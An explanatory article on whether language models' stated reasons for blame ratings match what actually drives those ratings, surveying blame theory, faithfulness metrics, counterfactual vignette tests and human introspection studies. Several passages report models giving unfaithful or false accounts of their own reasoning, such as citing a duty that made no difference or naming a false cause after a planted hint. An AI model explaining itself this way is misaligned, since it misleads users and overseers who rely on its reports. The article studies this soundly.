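# Do language models' justifications of blame match what drives their verdicts?

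## Blame, justification and faithfulness

Blame is a judgment that a person deserves criticism for something bad that they did or allowed to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) also counts resentment, rebuke and sanctions among the ways people blame. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce at least the judgment. When given a description of an accident and asked who is to blame, a model will normally name somebody, rate how much blame they deserve and give reasons. Those reasons can be good and still have had little to do with the verdict. Researchers can investigate this by changing a single fact in the description and asking the model again, since it will have no memory of its first answer.

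Suppose an intern in a workshop fits a machine's safety guard badly and the machine injures a colleague. The intern's supervisor had not inspected the work. A user tells a model this story and asks how much blame the supervisor deserves. The model answers "high" and explains that she had a duty to check. Its answer contains a blame rating, which is the degree of blame on a scale (here no, low, medium or high), and a justification, which is the written reasons for that rating. Psychologists call a short story like this, in which they can change one fact at a time, a vignette.

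The supervisor's rank or the severity of the injury might have driven the rating, and the sentence about duty would still read the same. Few readers would object to the answer in either case.

### Causation, responsibility and blame

The intern and the supervisor both helped to cause the injury, the intern by doing something and the supervisor by failing to do something that would have stopped it. People accept such failures as causes. In *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe give the example of an owner who lets a pit bull roam a park, where it bites a child. Observers blame the owner because a leash would have prevented the bite.

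Knowing what caused an outcome doesn't settle how responsible each person is for it. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes must flip before any single vote decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so the degree is 1. In the workshop example, it is 1 for both the intern and the supervisor, because either a careful intern or a diligent supervisor would have prevented the injury.

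Chockler and Halpern define blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility across the situations the agent had reason to think possible before acting, so it depends on what the agent knew or should have known. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and none of them knows which one rifle holds live bullets, the man with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a supervisor with good grounds to put the chance of a dangerous mistake at one in fifty has responsibility 1 for the injury but blame of only 1/50. The definition deliberately leaves out intentions, so a supervisor who skipped the check hoping for an accident would also score 1/50, which few people would accept as a measure of moral blame.

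Researchers in the psychological tradition draw the line between responsibility and blame differently. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) define responsibility as accountability for an event, given a person's causal part in it, their control over it, and any coercion or ignorance. Blame is the further judgment that the person deserves moral criticism after considering any justifications and excuses. Their benchmark of 7,639 questions for language models covers the two separately. In one template, which is close to the workshop case, an intern makes a mistake at work and the model has to judge both the intern and the supervisor.

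Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe would rather drop the term "responsibility", which they call "hopelessly equivocal" because researchers have used it to mean causation, foreknowledge, intention, obligation and blame itself. They also point out that someone who breaks a norm for a good reason is responsible for the act but does not deserve blame for it. A model's ratings of responsibility are therefore only indirect evidence of how it assigns blame.

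### The Path Model of Blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) presents the Path Model, which describes how people get from a bad event to a judgment of blame. The process begins when an observer notices that something has violated a norm, for example when a machine that should have been safe injures someone. The observer may already be angry or upset, but blame requires a target, so the observer next considers whether a person or group caused the event. If the machine's safety guard failed because of a hidden flaw in the metal, the process can stop there.

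If somebody did cause it, the observer asks whether they did so intentionally, and the next question depends on the answer. If a worker loosened the guard on purpose, the observer asks why. The worker would get very little blame for doing it to free a trapped hand, but a great deal if the reason was a grudge.

When nobody meant any harm, as in the workshop, the observer asks whether the person should have prevented the event and whether they could have. The first question is about obligation, a duty that comes from a role, a relationship or the situation. The second is about capacity, which covers both foreseeing the event and being able to stop it. Blame requires both obligation and capacity. Malle and colleagues expect people to settle obligation first, because it usually takes less information to judge. Knowing that she is the supervisor nearly settles her obligation, whereas her capacity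 depends on what she knew and whether she had time to look.

So an obligation to prevent harm matters mainly on the unintentional path. If the supervisor had sabotaged the guard herself, nobody would need to establish that she had a duty to inspect it. Yu and colleagues also identify unintentional outcomes and omissions as the cases where obligation is most relevant. "Because she had a duty to check" is therefore the right sort of reason for the workshop case, but it depends on the assumptions that her failure to check helped cause the injury, that she meant no harm, and that she was able to check.

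Yu and colleagues apply the word "intention" to the action, so a supervisor who deliberately skips an inspection has acted intentionally even if the resulting injury horrifies her. In the Path Model, the word applies to causing the injury, which she did not do intentionally.

Malle and colleagues have some direct evidence for the order of the steps, all of it from people. In one set of experiments, participants read bare descriptions of bad events and could ask for more information. They asked mostly about causes first, then about intention once they knew that a person was involved, then about reasons once they knew that the act was intentional. For unintentional events, they asked many questions about prevention, along with others about background details and other people's involvement. In another experiment, participants were told, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people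 take for an accident. They revised their blame more slowly when they next learned Eric's reason for doing it than when they learned whether he could have prevented it, as one would expect if they first had to change their judgment that the act was unintentional.

The evidence on obligation is thinner, because most studies of human judgment use stories in which the agent clearly had a duty, and never vary it. Yu and colleagues' intern-and-supervisor template varies foreknowledge, intention and capacity but fixes obligation by role, so on its own it cannot show whether obligation affects a model's rating.

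Other psychologists dispute that reasoning comes before blame. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argued that observers react spontaneously to a harmful event and then review the evidence in a way that favours blaming, a process he called blame validation. In his earlier experiment, people judged a speeding driver to be more of a cause of his accident when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that people may reasonably infer that the man with the cocaine is the more reckless driver. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, takes a position between them, that blame and causal reasoning influence each other. If Alicke is even partly right, the reason someone gives for blaming can be a product of the verdict, which is one of several ways people are mistaken about their own reasons.

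### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision. Researchers had often conflated the two. The drivers of a blame verdict are the features of a case that change the verdict when someone changes them and holds the rest fixed. A faithful justification names the drivers and does not attribute the verdict to features that made no difference.

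Suppose a researcher rewrites the workshop story so that inspection was the safety officer's job and the supervisor had no duty to check. The rating stays at "high". The researcher then restores the duty but describes the woman as a senior colleague instead of a supervisor, and the rating drops to "low". The job title drove the rating, so the model's explanation, "because she had a duty to check", is plausible but not faithful. "Because her title is supervisor" would have been faithful, but hardly anyone would have accepted it as a ground for blame.

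Jacovi and Goldberg think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge can't discover the error by reading more carefully. People's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility, since anyone who could see whether it matched the model's reasoning would not need it. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect how the system decided.

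Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they estimate faithfulness through proxies, some of which have exact formulas. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. If the duty accounted for one step of the supervisor's rating and her title for two, the justification would be partly faithful, and reporting that would be more useful than a yes or no.

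### Three kinds of text

It also matters where in a model's output the sentence about duty appeared. It may come from a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its answer, from a post-hoc explanation, which it writes afterward, or from a summary of hidden reasoning.

A chain of thought can change the verdict, because a model generates each piece of text from the text before it. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a study of housing choices rather than blame, compared three models' answers with and without a request to give reasons first. The request changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices studied. When a model is asked for reasons first, those reasons may therefore support a verdict that it would not otherwise have given.

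A post-hoc explanation comes too late to affect the answer, and nothing guarantees that it describes the answer's cause accurately. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted a hint in a model's reasoning that gave it grounds to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of its answer, and then asked why the item was missing. The study sorted the replies by whether they disclosed the hint, gave a specific but false cause, or stayed vague. These were not blame judgments either. In the workshop case, a similar mismatch would be reasoning that focuses on the supervisor's rank, followed by an explanation that mentions only her duty.

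Users of the leading commercial models mostly see summaries of the models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, states that the visible reasoning text is never the raw chain of thought and that a different model writes the summary. Many recent Claude models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers a summary on request. If a summary mentions the duty but not the job title, the reader cannot tell whether the title was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary.

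All three kinds of text may affect how far readers believe an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates a model's answers to hard mathematics and science problems, half of them wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. From the accuracy figures in the paper one can work out how often each group accepted right and wrong answers:

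| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% |
| Post-hoc case for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Post-hoc case for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and post-hoc explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their results for one-sided post-hoc explanations somewhat support this, but for chains of thought, nearly all of the gain in persuasion was on correct answers. The groups were also so small that a difference of a few points means little. Participants rated the chain of thought and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, even though these texts are supposed to record that process.

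### Supporting a verdict and reporting its cause

Philosophers have long distinguished reasons that favour an act from reasons that move someone to do it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*). A justification can give either kind. For example, a government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce child obesity, but introduce it because some ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The obesity argument is still sound, but it is not why the government acted. Similarly, the supervisor's duty can support a verdict of high blame without having caused the model to give it.

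A justification arguably only has to support its verdict. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a definition on which a justification explains why a decision is a good one, and may or may not do so by explaining how it was made. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that people who ask a model to explain itself want reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, rather than a report of the network's activations. It adds that human brains give no better access to their own workings.

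The ordinary practice of blaming gives this some support. Malle and colleagues observe that people accept "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but not the claim that a man deserves blame for reasons the speaker can't give. Blame needs warrant, meaning grounds that other people can examine even if the blamer is mistaken or lying. Others can read the supervisor's job description to find out whether she had a duty to check. If she had that duty and could have met it but did not, she deserves blame regardless of how the model reached its verdict.

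People use justifications to predict later decisions. Suppose a safety manager runs a year of accident reports through the model. After reading "because she had a duty to check", the manager expects supervisors without inspection duties to get low blame ratings. If the job title is what drives the ratings, those supervisors will get high ones, and one who appeals by proving that she had no such duty will be contesting something that never affected her rating. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test based on this use of explanations, called forward simulation, in which people see a case and an explanation and try to predict the model's decision without access to the model. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that account for human choices. It treats a coherent account as a rationale, and as an explanation only if there is evidence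 that it tracks what produced the choice.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Faithfulness, as used here, depends only on whether the rating would have changed without the duty, so the objection to tracing activations does not apply to it. They mainly disagree about whether a justification is good enough if it is true and sufficient but made no difference to the verdict. It may be good enough for a single case in which a person checks the grounds independently, but it is of little use to the safety manager, who has to know how the model will treat the next supervisor.

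## How to test whether a stated reason moved the verdict

A safety manager who wants to know whether the duty or the job title drives a model's ratings can write stories about supervisors who have one without the other, and see which of them the model blames. Psychologists do this systematically with a factorial vignette, a story written in every combination of the facts under study. In the workshop case, three such facts could be whether inspecting the guard was the supervisor's job, whether she had time to do it, and whether the injury was a cut or a lost hand. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions that are otherwise identical. The model rates each version many times, in a fresh conversation each time. Every fact, or factor, appears equally often with every combination of the others, so the severity of the injury can't explain a gap between the ratings with the duty and without it.

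Yu and colleagues followed a looser version of this plan in their vignettes, because the characters' roles fix some of the factors in the 11 templates. They also shuffled names and genders, varied the wording, and avoided stating the factors outright, since a model might otherwise learn to react to a phrase like "had a duty".

The usual summary of such an experiment is the average marginal component effect, which is the mean answer across all versions where a factor has one value, minus the mean across all versions where it has the other. If the four versions with the duty average 70 points of blame out of 100 and the four without it average 45, the effect of obligation is 25 points.

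*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this measure to compare language models with people on 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. It asked whether somebody caused an outcome or whether an act was morally permissible, not how much blame anyone deserved. Experts labelled each story for factors such as whether the harm was avoidable or inevitable. To find the effect of inevitability, the researchers averaged the "yes, permissible" answers over the stories with inevitable harm and subtracted the average over the stories with avoidable harm. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that the factor made no difference on average.

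Their stories came from different experiments and were not all versions of the same story. Stories with inevitable harm may also differ from the others in who benefits or how the harm comes about, and a difference in means would also reflect those differences. Using stories that cover every combination of these factors avoids the problem.

### Setting effects beside mentions

A marginal effect shows what moved the ratings but gives no information about the justifications. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives three definitions that relate the effect of a factor, which it calls a "concept", to the justifications. The paper studies multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes and medical cases, not blame, but the definitions fit any question with a fixed set of answers, including "no, low, medium or high".

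The causal concept effect measures how far the model's answers shift when one concept changes:

CE(x, C) = (1/k) × Σ KL( P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

Here x is the original question and C is the concept, such as the supervisor's job title. A counterfactual, x′, is a copy of the question that changes only the value of C. If C has k alternative values, there are k counterfactuals, and Σ adds up their results. Y is the model's answer, and P(Y | x) is the distribution of its answers to x, meaning the share of "no", "low", "medium" and "high" it would give if asked many times.

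Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is 0 when the two are identical. For each possible answer, the new probability is multiplied by the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and the results are added up. If the model says "high" 80% of the time and "low" 20% of the time when the woman is a supervisor, but 40% and 60% when she is changed to a senior colleague, the divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

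The explanation-implied effect is a mention rate, the share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason for the answer:

EE(x, C) = (1/(k + 1)) × Σ P(C ∈ E | x*)

E is the model's explanation, and C ∈ E means that the explanation presents C as having influenced the answer. The sum runs over the original question and its k counterfactuals, so x* stands for each of those k + 1 versions. In practice, Matton and colleagues counted only the explanations of the original question, because many of their counterfactuals deleted a fact and an explanation shouldn't cite a fact that is missing from the question.

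Faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

F(x) = r( CE(x, C₁), …, CE(x, Cₙ) ; EE(x, C₁), …, EE(x, Cₙ) )

C₁ to Cₙ are all the concepts in the question, and r is Pearson's correlation coefficient. It is +1 if mention rates rise in a straight line with effects, −1 if they fall in a straight line as effects rise, and 0 if there is no linear relation. A dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores.

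The definition holds the other concepts fixed to isolate the direct effect of the woman's title. Making her a supervisor might also give her a duty to inspect, and that duty might be what raises her rating. Matton and colleagues exclude such indirect effects because they expect an explanation to name what influenced the answer directly.

A second model, GPT-4o, automated this test so that people didn't have to write every vignette by hand. It listed the concepts in each question, rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed, and identified which concepts the explanations cited as influences on the answer. The model under test answered every version 50 times.

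### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures below are for a hypothetical model that rates the supervisor's blame from 0 to 100 in two sets of workshop stories. In one set she causes harm unintentionally by failing to inspect the guard, and in the other she loosens it herself, hoping for an accident. Within each set, the researcher varies the supervisor's obligation, her capacity and the severity of the injury. The effects are differences in mean rating, which are easier to read than divergences.

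| Factor | Mention rate, both sets | Effect, unintentional harm | Effect, intentional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 0.90 | 35 points | 2 points |
| Capacity | 0.60 | 20 points | 1 point |
| Outcome severity | 0.03 | 12 points | 12 points |

The correlation uses each entry's difference from its column's mean. The mention rates average 0.51, so their differences are +0.39, +0.09 and −0.48. The effects for unintentional harm average 22.33, so their differences are +12.67, −2.33 and −10.33. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 9.69. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(0.3906 × 272.67) = 10.32, gives a correlation of about +0.94. The same steps for intentional harm give −4.89 / 5.38, or about −0.91.

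So the same justifications are largely faithful in one set of stories and badly unfaithful in the other, though the model's ratings are reasonable enough in both. Once the supervisor has sabotaged the guard, duty and capacity hardly affect the ratings, as the Path Model would suggest. But both still appear in the justifications, so a reader couldn't tell from those that they had stopped mattering to the ratings.

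Severity moves the rating for unintentional harm by 12 points, more than half as much as capacity does, yet 97% of the justifications don't mention it. This omission barely lowers the correlation of +0.94, because severity has the smallest effect of the three factors and the lowest mention rate. The correlation would be the same if every effect were a tenth of the size.

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two office workers was productive, a wheelchair user typing on a laptop or a jogger writing in a notebook. Its explanations scored 0.84 for faithfulness, although they never cited the workers' physical abilities, which had an effect of 0.13 on its answers. They always cited what the workers were doing, which had an effect of 0.22. Anyone who uses such a score therefore also needs to see each factor's effect and how often the explanations cited it.

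Averaging can also mislead. Mixing the two sets of invented stories half and half gives average marginal effects of 18.5, 10.5 and 12 points, which have a correlation of +0.64 with the mention rates. Averaging the two correlations instead, as Matton and colleagues do across questions, gives about 0.01. Neither figure describes how well the model's explanations match its verdicts in either kind of story. For blame, it makes sense to report results for intentional and unintentional harm separately before averaging.

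### Predicting the next answer

Forward simulation, the prediction test that Jacovi and Goldberg described, has a version for language models that doesn't depend on counting mentions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have one model answer a question and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and has to say how the first model will answer a similar question. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it, and the researchers then check both predictions against what the first model does. They call the result normalized simulatability gain:

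NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor guesses the ratings in 100 accident reports. It gets 70 right from the earlier answers alone and 79 when it also sees the explanations. Its accuracy rises by 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse. The baseline matters because a predictor that has just seen one supervisor rated "high" can guess "high" for the next one and will often be right. Earlier tests that reported only the accuracy with explanations credited the explanations for those correct guesses.

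Dividing by the room for improvement makes the score unstable when the baseline is good. If the baseline gets 95 of 100 guesses right, one more correct guess raises the score by 0.2.

Mayne and colleagues tried this on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit, and on dilemmas about self-driving cars, but not on judgments of blame. They distinguish two ways an explanation can fail. A spurious attribution gives weight to a feature that made no difference, as the invented model does with duty in the sabotage stories. A critical omission leaves out a feature that did make a difference, as that model does with severity. The NSG combines both with everything else that makes a prediction go wrong, so somebody still has to look at individual cases to find out which factor is at fault.

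The score also depends on which model does the predicting. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of about 0.34. With GPT-5 mini, which was more accurate without explanations, they raised it from 77.9% to 83.2%, an NSG of about 0.24. Without explanations, all five predictors expected too much change, predicting a different answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations cut that error by roughly a third to a half. Mayne and colleagues count this in the explanations' favour. But some of the gain may come from making the predictor expect less change in general, which a text could do without revealing much about how the explained model decides. They therefore also compared each model's explanations with ones that other models had written for the same answer.

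### What can mislead these tests

Suppose the supervisor's contract required her to inspect the guard, and she had also promised the intern that she would. When a researcher deletes only the contract or only the promise, the rating stays at "high". It falls only when both are gone. Each fact was enough by itself, so deleting one at a time shows no effect for either, and a justification that cites the contract looks unfaithful. The definition of a driver misses both facts for the same reason. Nie and colleagues label the events in their stories as disjunctive causes if any one of them is enough for the outcome, and conjunctive causes if all of them are needed. Researchers can catch the disjunctive case by testing an extra version of the story with both facts removed.

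Deleting a fact can also fail as a test, because the model may infer the fact from what remains. One of the medical questions that Matton and colleagues used describes a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice, is "noted to be anorexic", calls herself fat and refuses hospital meals. All three models they tested cited her eating disorder every time, yet removing the words about anorexia had almost no effect on their answers. This result makes the explanations look unfaithful, but Matton and colleagues suspect that the models inferred the diagnosis from the refused meals. The same problem can arise with blame vignettes, because a model will probably assume that a supervisor has some duties even if the vignette doesn't mention them. It is safer to replace a fact than to delete it, for instance by stating that inspections were the safety officer's job.

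Some factors are difficult or impossible to vary separately. In one of the stories that Yu and colleagues use, a general orders a strike on either of two buildings. A platoon leader knows that there are workers in one of them and chooses that one, and a soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the order. If a model blames the soldier less than the platoon leader, the reason may be the soldier's low rank or the fact that he was following orders, and it is hard to change one without changing the other. Intention and foresight are also linked, since nobody can plan an injury they can't foresee. Matton and colleagues checked 15 questions from each of their two datasets and found two in each with concepts linked in this way, such as a patient's symptoms and her reason for seeing a doctor.

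Even when two factors can vary separately, an edit meant to change one may change both. GPT-4o was supposed to change only the races in a question about a Black man and a White woman, but it changed the genders too. Matton and colleagues inspected 50 rewritten questions from each dataset and found errors in 6% of one sample and 10% of the other. Most of these edits missed a mention of the concept or also changed a different one. They checked by hand the edits behind every question they discuss individually, so the errors are mainly a concern for the dataset averages. In the workshop story, replacing "supervisor" with "senior colleague" removes a title but perhaps also her authority over the intern. Rewording the story a few times without changing any factor would at least show how much the wording alone can move the rating.

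A divergence measures how much an edit changes a model's answers, but not in which direction. If a model answers "high" half the time and "low" half the time, an edit that raises "high" to 80% and an edit that lowers it to 20% both score 0.19. A justification that the supervisor's apology reduced her blame would therefore look faithful even if the apology had increased it. Kullback–Leibler divergence also ignores the order of the answers, so a move from "high" to "medium" can count as much as a move from "high" to "no". Matton and colleagues note that other distances would fit their definition, including the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the answers move along the scale. It still doesn't show the direction. A difference in mean ratings does, but opposite effects cancel in the average, so a factor that adds 10 points in half the stories and subtracts 10 in the rest has an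 average effect of zero.

Models also vary from one answer to the next. If a model says "high" half the time, two batches of 50 answers to the same story will differ in their share of "high" by about 8 percentage points on average. Because a divergence can't be negative, this noise always looks like an effect. Matton and colleagues deal with it by pooling, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size across a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. They also pool the correlations, since a question usually has fewer than ten concepts. Even so, the wheelchair question's correlation of 0.84 had a plausible range of 0.26 to 1.00. A correlation over three factors, like the one in the invented example, would mean very little without many more stories.

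Random variation in a model's answers limits the NSG, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that contradicts itself. Mayne and colleagues put the same questions to two models repeatedly and calculated the highest score a predictor could get, which comes from always naming the model's most likely answer. That score was 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were about 0.35 for both. Inconsistency explains part of the shortfall, but most of it has some other cause.

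Tests that count only flipped verdicts can greatly overstate how faithful explanations are. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, examines a score that counts a failure only when an edit flips the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the edit. If 100 edits flip four answers and the explanations mention none of those four edits, the score is 0.96. The paper therefore also reports the share of answer-flipping edits that the explanations mention, which is zero in this example, and the correlation between mentions and the size of the shift in the model's scores. The correlation is better for studying blame, because an edit may lower a blame rating from 80 to 65 while the verdict remains "high".

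A model could also pass the flip test by listing every fact in the story, since no influential edit would then go unmentioned. Matton and colleagues' definition gives such a model no score, because a correlation can't be computed when every fact is mentioned at the same rate. If the model lists nearly everything, a few chance omissions determine the score. The NSG handles this case better, because an explanation that names the duty, the title, the injury and the weather does little to help the predictor identify which of them affects the verdict.

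### One fact or several

Mayne and colleagues object more generally to changing one fact at a time, and they name Matton and colleagues among those who do it. Large models may combine features in complicated ways, and editing a single feature doesn't test whether an explanation captures the combination. Such edits can also produce impossible or implausible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to their own data, they got a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive earning less than $3,000 a month. They prefer to take counterfactuals from real records that differ from the original in at most two features.

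Studies of blame need to test combinations of factors because the effect of one can depend on another. In the invented example, varying the supervisor's duty has an effect of 35 points when she causes the accident unintentionally, but only 2 points when she means to cause it. A researcher who varied her duty only in the stories about unintentional harm would miss this difference.

A factorial vignette already shows when the effect of one fact depends on another, because it repeats each one-fact comparison under every combination of the other facts. But it requires many answers. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 versions, and 50 answers to each make 51,200. The impossible patients come mostly from automatic editing, and people who write their own vignettes can avoid them. Mayne and colleagues largely concede this when they use an adapted form of the method on questions about stereotypes and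 instruct a strong model to avoid impossible edits.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the main argument for single edits, that if two prompts differ in only one way, that difference causes any change in the model's behaviour. It adds that a single comparison is noisy, so the claim holds only over many comparisons. If two features change at once and the rating moves, we can't tell which feature moved it.

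Real records also preserve the correlations a researcher needs to break. If nearly every supervisor in a year of accident reports had a duty to inspect, a researcher can't tell from those reports whether a model is reacting to the duty or to the title. The model's rating of a supervisor with no such duty would settle the question, though such a case may be rare and slightly artificial.

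## How well people report what drives their own blame

A model whose justifications miss some of what drives its verdicts may be doing no worse than a person. Psychologists ran similar tests on people long before language models existed. Most of these experiments were about liking, permissibility or intention, and only a few were about blame.

### Reports as guesses

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly cause one like it, rather than by remembering how they made it. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

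Another of their studies is closer to blame, because people got cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold and intolerant. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found all three irritating. Those students said that his accent had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they rated it. Similarly, someone who first blames a supervisor and then finds her careless could mistakenly believe that her carelessness led them to blame her.

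Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers independently varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, had her spill coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such facts would influence the ratings. The table gives the correlations across the five facts.

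| Quality rated | Readers' reports with true effects | Readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three qualities, both groups made similar errors. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report counts as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

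The three low figures are imprecise, because five facts are very few for a correlation. They also compare averages over many readers, which can't show whether any one reader knew her own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that their review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to want. It also objects to the comparison with observers. A reader who knew her own reasons perfectly would still agree with an observer who guessed well, so their agreement doesn't show that she was guessing.

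Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the causes of their judgments accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, especially where a culture or profession has clear rules about what should count. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, for example, could say with some accuracy how much weight they gave to different indicators, perhaps because they had learned those weights in training. Blame has many such rules, so on this account people should be fairly good at reporting that a duty mattered to them but poor at reporting the influence of something like the supervisor's looks.

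### Principles people follow but cannot state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles of harm. They asked how permissible an act was, which is a different question from how much blame the agent deserves. In their stories, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people:

- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path, so that his body slows it.
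- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall.
- Frank pushes the man off with his own hands.
- Dennis diverts the boxcar onto a side track, and his lever also happens to drop a man in front of it there.

Comparing Evan with Jeff tests whether people think it worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act. Comparing Evan with Frank tests whether they think harm is worse when it involves physical contact, and comparing Evan with Dennis tests whether they think it worse to use a death as a means than to accept it as a side effect. Six pairs of stories tested each principle. The 332 participants rated every act on a scale from forbidden to obligatory, and in 17 of the 18 pairs their average ratings differed significantly in the expected direction.

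Participants then saw up to five pairs in which their own ratings had followed one of the principles. The two stories appeared side by side, with a reminder of which act they had found more permissible, and they had to explain the difference. The researchers sorted 526 explanations, some of which fell into more than one category:

| Explanation | Action or omission | Contact or none | Means or side effect |
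|---|---|---|---|
| Cited a difference that could account for the ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Cited a difference that could not | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to explain | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Assumed facts not in the story or claimed a slip | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Of the adequate explanations, 95% named the principle that the pair was designed to test. People could usually say that acting seemed worse than failing to act, but fewer than a third could explain why they had judged Evan and Dennis differently. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) used a large web sample to study the distinction between cases like Evan's and Dennis's, which philosophers call the principle of double effect.

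People were often unwilling to endorse the principle about physical contact. One participant wrote of having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". A person may therefore be able to identify what drove their verdict but leave it out of their justification because it sounds like a bad reason.

The 32% may not apply to more obvious differences than the one between Evan and Dennis. Both know that a man will die, and they differ only in whether his death is part of the plan. The Path Model distinguishes harm caused on purpose from harm caused by accident, which is a much more obvious difference. People can probably report it more easily, but this experiment didn't test that.

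The participants also had more help than people normally get, because they saw two nearly identical stories together. Someone explaining a single verdict has nothing to compare it with. Cushman and colleagues add that people may have worked out a principle only when they had to explain themselves, so naming it doesn't prove that they had reasoned from it. This possibility matters for theories of conscious reasoning but less for faithfulness, since an explanation worked out afterward is still faithful if it identifies what drove the verdict.

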